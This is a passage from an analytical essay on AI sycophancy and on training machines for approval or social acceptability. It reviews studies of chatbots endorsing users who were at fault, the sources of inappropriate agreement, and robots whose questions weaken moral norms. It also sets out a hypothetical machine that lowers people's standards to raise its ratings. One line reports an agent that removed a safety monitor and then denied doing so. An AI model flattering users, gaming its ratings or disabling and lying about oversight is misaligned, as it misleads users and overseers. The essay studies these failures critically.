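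The company promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to test for sycophancy before each release. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight. These changes help because they add checks that an answer can't pass just by being pleasing.

### Advice about quarrels

Sycophancy matters more when people ask for advice about how to treat each other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on personal questions and found that they endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's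 side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

The Decoder describes one of the questions, from someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home because there are no bins. GPT-4o's reply called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table compares those who got endorsement with those who got criticism.

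| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Three-quarters of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who received endorsement. Yet participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality, and in the live chat they were 13 per cent more inclined to come back after endorsement. Neither a cooler tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI reduced the effect of endorsement on their judgment.

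These experiments compare praise with criticism, and none included people who got no advice, so they don't show that a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than having no chatbot. In the live chat, nobody had established who was to blame for the real quarrels, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. But a chatbot that endorses whatever its user did doesn't help to find out which of them should apologise.

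In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making their final choice, some chatted with an ordinary chatbot, some chatted with one told to be more sycophantic, and a comparison group got no advice.

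The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Most of the 249 experts surveyed expected such advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart. Instead, it brought their choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot had a weaker effect, but its users still ended up no further apart than people who had no chat.

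Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn something from the facts. The two studies can both be right, because this is easier with an investment than with a quarrel, where the chatbot hears only one side and the user is judging herself.

They also differ about what users want. Cheng and colleagues fear that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and that sycophancy was not rising over time across 102 other models. Perhaps people like a chatbot to agree with them up to a point, and developers have already roughly found that point. This would explain why sycophancy isn't getting worse, but it gives no reason to expect sycophancy to go away.

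### Where the flattery comes from

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count as sycophancy only *inappropriate agreement*, where a model goes along with a claim it ought to correct or question. Working at Meta, they looked for its causes in three places.

They first used three collections of human ratings to test whether people tend to prefer the more agreeable of two answers. The "gap" in the table is how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus how often it was less agreeable.

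| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally | Less | Gap, in points | Gap when the user's moral claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is fairly weak, and much of it comes from cases where agreeing is appropriate. This counts against the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter because they like flattery. But the last column shows that the preference depends heavily on who is judging and what task they are given. In Chatbot Arena, ordinary users vote for whichever answer they like. For Community Alignment, researchers recruited people in five countries to study how values differ, and these participants slightly preferred answers that didn't endorse a mistaken moral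 claim. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues only examined the ratings and didn't train a model on them. The selection arithmetic also suggests that even a weak preference could have large effects if training optimizes for it strongly enough.

Developers now often have another language model rate answers using written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on criteria that stressed the value and another on criteria that stressed its opposite. After 1,000 steps of training, the copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared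 with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. This gap is small, but it had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked those 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had no consistent effect.

The largest effect came after training, when models were given the kind of user profile that many chatbots keep. The researchers gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average when a one-paragraph profile of the imaginary user came directly before the message. It rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, and a long run of mathematics and science questions slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The models also agreed inappropriately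 more often with users who gave little sign of being open to disagreement (34 per cent) than with those who seemed most open to it (14 per cent).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting ratings from more representative groups and checking that training data doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. They would also leave profiles out when a question calls for plain facts or disagreement. These remedies are sensible, but they require judging which claims need correcting, and the ratings don't show which claims those are. The study used a language model to make that judgment, and it matched the majority of three researchers on 92 per cent of 299 examples.

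### A robot's question

So far, people's standards have stayed the same while machines learned to satisfy them. A machine can also change the standards.

Many robots are programmed to ask for clarification whenever an instruction is ambiguous, before they check whether it is acceptable. If someone says "punch Sean" and there are two Seans, the robot asks which one. It might refuse to punch either, but the question suggests that it is willing. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, asked 47 people how permissible it would be for a robot to destroy one of two important computers. The average answer was 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. After the participants imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the left or the right one, the average rose to 3.8.

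The earlier experiment had no control group, so people may have just got used to the idea of knocking over a computer. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people videos of a real robot. Half saw a man tell it to knock over the computer, and half saw him tell it to inspect the computer. In both videos, the robot asked which computer he meant. Ratings of how permissible it would be to knock over a computer rose about one standard deviation more in the group that saw him tell the robot to do so. But the man's request alone could have caused this difference, regardless of the robot's reply.

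*Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) therefore used the same request in two videos. In both, a man alone in an office decides that he deserves a bonus and tells the robot to steal the cash box. In one, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says that it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. Of the 80 participants, those who saw the robot ask the question found it more permissible for the robot to steal the box than those who saw it refuse. The robot's answer evidently made a difference, but without a third group we can't tell how much the question weakened the norm against stealing and how much the refusal strengthened it. All three studies measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last or change what anybody does.

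The refusal came from a program that Jackson and Williams had written to fix the problem. It first simulates each possible meaning of an instruction. If several are acceptable, the robot asks only about those. If only one is acceptable, the robot assumes the speaker meant that one. If none is, the robot explains why it can't obey.

A machine that seeks approval could benefit from changing people's minds, though these robots had no such aim. Suppose that a robot's work earns 6 out of 10 each day from people with strict standards. It could spend the first day persuading them that sloppy work is fine, which would earn only 3 that day but 8 on each of the next nine. Over ten days it would collect 75 points instead of 60. A program like TAMER, which considers only the next reaction, would have no reason to do this, and neither would Arthur, which picks each act for its own rating. But many learning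 programs try to maximise their total reward over time, and lowering people's standards can increase that total. Smith's litigant knew that bribing his judges had made their verdict worthless, but a machine's designers might see its ratings rise and think that its work had improved.

### Perfect ratings

Some of these failures happen because people rate something before they have seen enough or waited long enough, and better measurement would prevent them. The people who rated the robot hand would have marked it down if they had seen it from the side. A user may regret a thumbs-up once she has acted on the advice, and simulating the outcome before she gives a rating, as in *RLHS*, could help.

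Other failures would survive even if engineers could read everyone's approval perfectly. The selection arithmetic can show the difference if we split the error in two:

rating = rightness + (approval − rightness) + (rating − approval)

The middle term is the difference between what people approve of and what is right, and the last term is the error in measuring approval. Better measurement reduces only the last term. Suppose that rightness varies with a standard deviation of 1, and each of these two errors with a standard deviation of 2. The best-rated of 100 acts then has an expected rightness of 2.51 / √9, or about 0.8. With perfect measurement, this rises to 2.51 / √5, or about 1.1. Choosing by rightness itself would give about 2.5, so most of the loss remains even when approval is measured perfectly.

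One source of the middle term is that some people want flattery and would still want it after thinking it over. Another is that machines collect approval only from their users, so the friend who never got an apology had no way to register disapproval. People also disagree with one another. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that a single default personality couldn't suit all of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. And if a machine has lowered people's standards, even a perfect measure of their approval will reflect the lower standards.

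Ana's family would prefer the robot to lie to her about her savings. They know all the facts, and more time to think wouldn't change their minds. If the robot learns from their approval, measuring that approval better can only remove the chance that the robot misreads them and tells her the truth.

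## Should a machine aim at what is acceptable instead of what is right?

If a robot that models approval perfectly would lie to Ana, engineers might decide to build robots that do what is right instead. They would then have to know what is right, and some researchers doubt that people will ever agree about it. These researchers recommend aiming at social acceptability, because engineers can observe what a group tolerates and a machine can learn it.

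### Leaving moral theory out

Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil proposed this for robots in *From social interaction to ethical AI* (2018). They would handle robot ethics solely through social norms and acceptability. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines that learn increasingly act in morally sensitive situations, and some have caused public outcry.
2. Much of the debate about them concerns dilemmas on which people themselves disagree.
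3. People may never agree on a universal standard for such dilemmas, so engineers can't build one in.
4. People do react to what a robot does, and it can learn from their reactions what they find acceptable.
5. So engineers should aim for acceptable behaviour.

*From social interaction to ethical AI* (University of Oxford, 2019), a talk announcement, adds that designers can't vet a machine in the usual way if it keeps changing through contact with people after its release.

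The argument for aiming at what is acceptable works well for small matters. Someone who had solved every moral dilemma still couldn't say how close a robot should stand to a stranger in a lift, but the people in the lift could quickly teach it. The argument is weaker on serious matters, because people who disagree about hard dilemmas can still agree about easy cases. They disagree about whether a robot may sacrifice one miner to save four, but hardly anyone thinks it may push a patient down the stairs to save time.

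People also disagree about what is acceptable, so an engineer has to make a moral choice about whose reactions the robot will learn from. If nobody can check in advance what a robot will learn, that seems a good reason to fix some limits before selling it.

### Living together without agreeing

Leibo and colleagues make a more ambitious argument about whole societies. They ask "how can we live together?" and reject the common answer that people deep down share an objective and disagree only because they misunderstand things. They think much research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, assumes this answer.

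Their clearest example is humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, an idea the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky imagined religious fundamentalists about to finish a superintelligent machine who stop to consider how they would feel if an atheist were building it. In the story, the two sides accept each other's arguments, and neither imposes its morality on the other.

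Leibo and colleagues doubt that real disagreements end this way. They think societies hold together because they have ways of handling conflict, such as courts, legislatures and norms. In many cultures, for example, it is impolite to discuss politics in certain company, which helps people share a meal without having to settle their political disagreements.

They also borrow from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that each culture has its own detailed, "thick" morality. People feel a breach of rules specific to their culture as keenly as a breach of rules that every culture shares, and may not know which are which. A morality that pleased everyone would have to be very "thin", leaving out most of that detail.

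Leibo and colleagues conclude that engineers shouldn't look for one standard for all machines. They would like many AI systems that different communities could adapt, so that a comedy-writing system could swear but a kindergarten's could not. They think language models make this practical. Safety researchers once worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. Now someone can simply tell the robot to behave as a human janitor would.

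Leibo and colleagues developed the view in *Societal and technological progress* (2025), which compares society to a patchwork quilt held together by conventions, institutions and negotiation. They would rather resolve conflicts than reduce disagreement. They also warn that inappropriate behaviour by machines could erode public trust and provoke counterproductive regulation.

This is a persuasive account of how people keep the peace, but a peaceful arrangement can still be unjust. A court that always ruled for masters against their servants would resolve disputes quickly, and the servants might put up with it for a century. To call it a bad court, we need a standard besides stability. Leibo and colleagues have one they call *collective flourishing*, which includes cooperation, adaptation and innovation. But then machine designers need to agree at least that flourishing matters, and probably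 also on whose flourishing counts.

Leibo and colleagues also don't think that being appropriate is the same as being right. They write that "there is no neat mapping of 'appropriate' to 'morally good'", and mention slavery as something people once considered appropriate. They also cite research showing that women volunteer for thankless tasks at work more often than men, and that colleagues ask them to more often. An office assistant that learned what its users found appropriate might keep asking women to take the minutes, and perhaps nobody would complain. Leibo and colleagues recommend norms as a guide for machines but admit that the norms may be bad, so they don't make the constitutive claim.

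### Learning whom to punish

Norms need people to enforce them, and several of the same researchers have built simulated agents that learn to enforce them. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) present their design, the *Classifier Norm Model*, in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. The agents play a video game in which they can punish others nearby by zapping them. One zap freezes the victim for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the victim from the game for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

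Each agent learns as follows:

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, every agent receives a record of what the first one saw and whether it zapped. A zap counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
2. Each agent uses these records to train a *classifier*, a program that estimates the probability *q* that the group would punish in a given situation.
3. When the agent zaps somebody, it earns a bonus if *q* is at least 0.5 and pays a penalty if *q* is lower. It gets neither if it holds fire.
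4. The agent tries to maximise these bonuses together with its ordinary rewards, which come from eating and from avoiding zaps.

In the second step, the classifier's error on each record is −log(*q*) if there was a zap and −log(1 − *q*) if there wasn't. If it estimates *q* at 0.9, the error is about 0.1 when a zap follows and 2.3 when none does, so the error is largest when the classifier assigns a high probability to the wrong outcome. In the third step, the penalty is usually twice the bonus.

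The classifier models approval, but the agent isn't rewarded simply for being approved of. It gets a bonus for punishing what the group punishes, and it behaves well itself because being zapped reduces its reward. Adam Smith would have seen only a dread of punishment in this, and no love of praise, let alone of praiseworthiness.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in two games. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Everyone therefore gains if they all plant the same colour, but half the agents get double the reward from red berries and the other half from green. In *Clean Up with Startup Problem*, agents eat apples, which grow only if the group cleans up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other. In both games, an agent earns more by eating while others work. Agents change colour according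 to what they have just done, so freeloaders are easy to spot.

Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the pollution game, groups with the classifier collected more reward on average than similar groups without it, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. In the berry game, the most common berry came to make up more than half of the total. Agents with the classifier punished about as often as those without it in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the gain in reward must have come from punishing different agents.

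The researchers then changed parts of the design in the pollution game, with ten runs for each change:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifier keeps learning to the end | Rewards rise sharply at first, then fall quickly |
| Agents learn only from zaps they see themselves | Better than no classifier, but worse than public records |
| Bonus and penalty are equal | Slightly worse, but still better than no classifier |

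Because of the first result, they normally stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. They aren't sure what caused that result, but one possibility is that once nobody misbehaves, the classifier gets no more examples of misbehaviour and loses the ability to recognise it.

### Blue berries and silly rules

Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early, and to punish those who don't work, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved and the group keeps planting it.

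Suppose that growth is simply proportional, so that an even mix of colours yields a third as many berries as a single colour. A favourite berry is worth 2 and any other is worth 1. Ignoring the costs of planting and punishment, the average agent would do as follows:

- With an even mix, a berry is worth 4/3 on average, and a third as many grow, which gives 0.44.
- If everything is blue, every berry is worth 1, which gives 1.
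- If everything is red or everything is green, half the agents get 2 and half get 1, which gives 1.5.

The blue norm is more than twice as good as having no norm, and a third worse than either of the other norms. An agent in a blue group would therefore be right to value the group's norm and to want a different one. But if it started planting red by itself, it would gain little and the other agents would zap it.

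A norm can be useful even when the act it forbids is harmless. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had to learn to avoid a poisonous berry whose effects were delayed. The agents learned to avoid it better when others punished anyone who ate it. They did better still when a second, harmless berry was also taboo, because the extra rule gave them more practice in enforcement. The programmers wrote these taboos, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues let the agents find their own.

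This is awkward for the evidential claim, because the group gains from condemning the harmless berry even though its disapproval is not evidence that eating the berry is harmful. It is also easier to call a rule silly when it concerns berries than when it concerns marriage. If a group practised enforcing rules by punishing people for their choice of spouse, the victims would have a strong complaint, however well everyone then cooperated.

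### Whose disapproval teaches the machine

Only agents that can zap influence the norms the classifiers learn. An agent that never gets within range of one that mistreats it leaves no record, and an agent that is in range but doesn't zap, for whatever reason, is counted as approving. A household robot that learned from sanctions would have the same problem. It would record silence as consent, even though Ana is silent because she doesn't know about the theft, and a servant might be silent because she could lose her job by complaining. Zaps can also be misleading, because agents zap rivals to get at their food, and the records don't distinguish greed from disapproval. If a bully zapped everyone near his berries, the classifiers would learn that approaching them is wrong.

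The rule in the third step creates a different problem for minorities, because it magnifies majorities. Suppose the group punishes a certain act 60 per cent of the time. An accurate classifier sets *q* at 0.6, so agents earn the bonus whenever they punish the act. If nothing else is at stake, they will soon punish it every time. If the group punished the act only 40 per cent of the time, agents would soon never punish it.

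Leibo and colleagues would give different communities different machines. This helps minorities that have a community of their own, but it does less for a minority within a community. If the elders of a strict sect adapt the sect's tutoring program, it may tell a girl who wants to study medicine that girls don't do that. She needs access to a machine that her community hasn't adapted.

The reformer who opposes beating servants fares worst. She receives a penalty when she scolds a master, because the group would hardly ever do so. Her neighbours receive a bonus when they scold her for making trouble. A town of such agents would cooperate very well but would continue to beat servants.

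Leibo and colleagues can answer that norms do change, because small communities try out new customs and others can choose to adopt them. Many norms probably improve this way, but somebody has to be the first to do what her neighbours still find inappropriate. Human groups usually contain a few people stubborn enough to do this. A million copies of one well-behaved machine might include none, and if they also helped to enforce the old norm, they would make it harder for people to break it. A machine that follows norms should therefore at least be slow to punish people who argue against them.

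### A rulebook with five values

OpenAI takes another approach in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision in October 2026, with the aim that models should understand people's values well enough to use judgment where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values:

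- *faithfulness to human intent*, the foundation, means helping people pursue what matters to them;
- *harm minimisation* means respecting firm safety limits and considering foreseeable consequences;
- *honesty and transparency* means being truthful about what the model knows and does;
- *human agency* means helping people to grasp their situation and make their own decisions;
- *care* means considering everyone whom the model's work touches, being dependable and keeping to the social and professional norms that apply.

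Acceptability is part of one of the five values. Because care covers everyone affected, it could protect the woman downstairs from vacuuming at six in the morning even if no machine ever detected her disapproval.

The Spec also warns against approval as a target. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" lets people down in cases they didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that he may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of his regret as his decision. This is a sensible limit on Christiano's idea of acting on what an overseer would approve of after long reflection, since the real person may never reflect, or may reflect and send the email anyway.

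OpenAI does not let its models directly pursue what is good, for a reason that resembles Leibo and colleagues' worry about imposing values. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, the company would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models obeyed only the instructions that it thought would benefit society. Models therefore follow a *chain of command*, in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

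That reduces the number of moral questions OpenAI has to answer, but somebody still chose the five values and the firm limits. Mowshowitz points out that the values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI has played down earlier instructions to love humanity and be curious. He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its model, Claude, which stresses character.

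Writing a value down doesn't make a machine act on it, either. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A week earlier, the company had said one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI is testing new training methods, but if it judges honesty by asking people which answers seem honest, it will face the problems of training for approval again.

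### Rules that people have argued over

Engineers could also ask people to work out together how a machine should behave. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to mediate between people who disagree about political questions. Members of a small group write down their opinions, and the model drafts several statements for the whole group. A second program predicts how each member would rank the drafts and picks the one with the best support overall. The members criticise this draft, and the model revises it. Participants preferred the results to statements by human mediators, and members of a group often moved closer to agreement.

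This mediator also contains an approval model, but it predicts people's agreement with a written position, and they can correct it straight away. A minority can give its reasons instead of only having its votes counted, as in a survey.

Leibo and colleagues cite the study and Yudkowsky's essay when they describe the search for an objective that everyone's better self would endorse. That seems a little unfair to the study, because deliberation can produce a rule without producing shared values, which is what Leibo and colleagues want from institutions. A religious family and an atheist one can agree that the village school should close on Sundays, one for church and the other for football. Deliberation can also produce a bad rule, if everyone taking part shares a prejudice or the people the rule would hurt aren't there.

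### Ana's question again

Suppose Ana once more asks the robot, in front of her family, whether her money is still in the bank.

A robot that aims at what is acceptable has to identify its setting, because standards differ between groups. The family in this living room accepts the lie, but professional carers probably wouldn't, and most of the country would be appalled. Rolf, Crook and Steil's proposal therefore gives the right answer if the robot learned what is acceptable from the country or the profession, but the wrong one if it learned from the family.

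The Classifier Norm Model has the same weakness. If the relatives scold anyone who mentions money, a robot that saw only this household might do worse than lie, because it would learn to scold the honest carer. With public records from thousands of households, it would more likely learn that people condemn those who rob their mothers. Learning from public sanctions also worked better in the pollution game, though perhaps only because the agents had more examples.

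Leibo and colleagues' theory suggests, as none of the earlier rating schemes did, that the robot doesn't have to settle the quarrel itself, because societies have institutions for this. It could avoid the subject at the table and tell the social worker, who can find out what happened and call the police if necessary. This may be the best thing it can do in a country with decent protection for old people, but it won't help where officials regard a mother's savings as her sons' property.

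Under the Model Spec, honesty rules out telling Ana that the money is all there, and respect for human agency is a reason to give her the facts while she can still act on them. What the robot should say depends largely on whether it takes its instructions from Ana or from the relatives who set it up. If they had told it never to discuss her finances, it might say that it can't talk about money and that she should ask the bank. That answer would be honest but incomplete, and it would leave a forgetful woman to contact the bank herself.

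A panel of older people, relatives and carers would deliberate long before Ana asks. Like Scanlon's test, it might let a robot postpone bad news but not lie to protect a thief. Ana's relatives would find it hard to argue openly for a different rule. The panel might well split over the harder case, where the money is gone for good and she asks again every morning. If somebody had asked Ana before her memory failed, she could have said what she would want.
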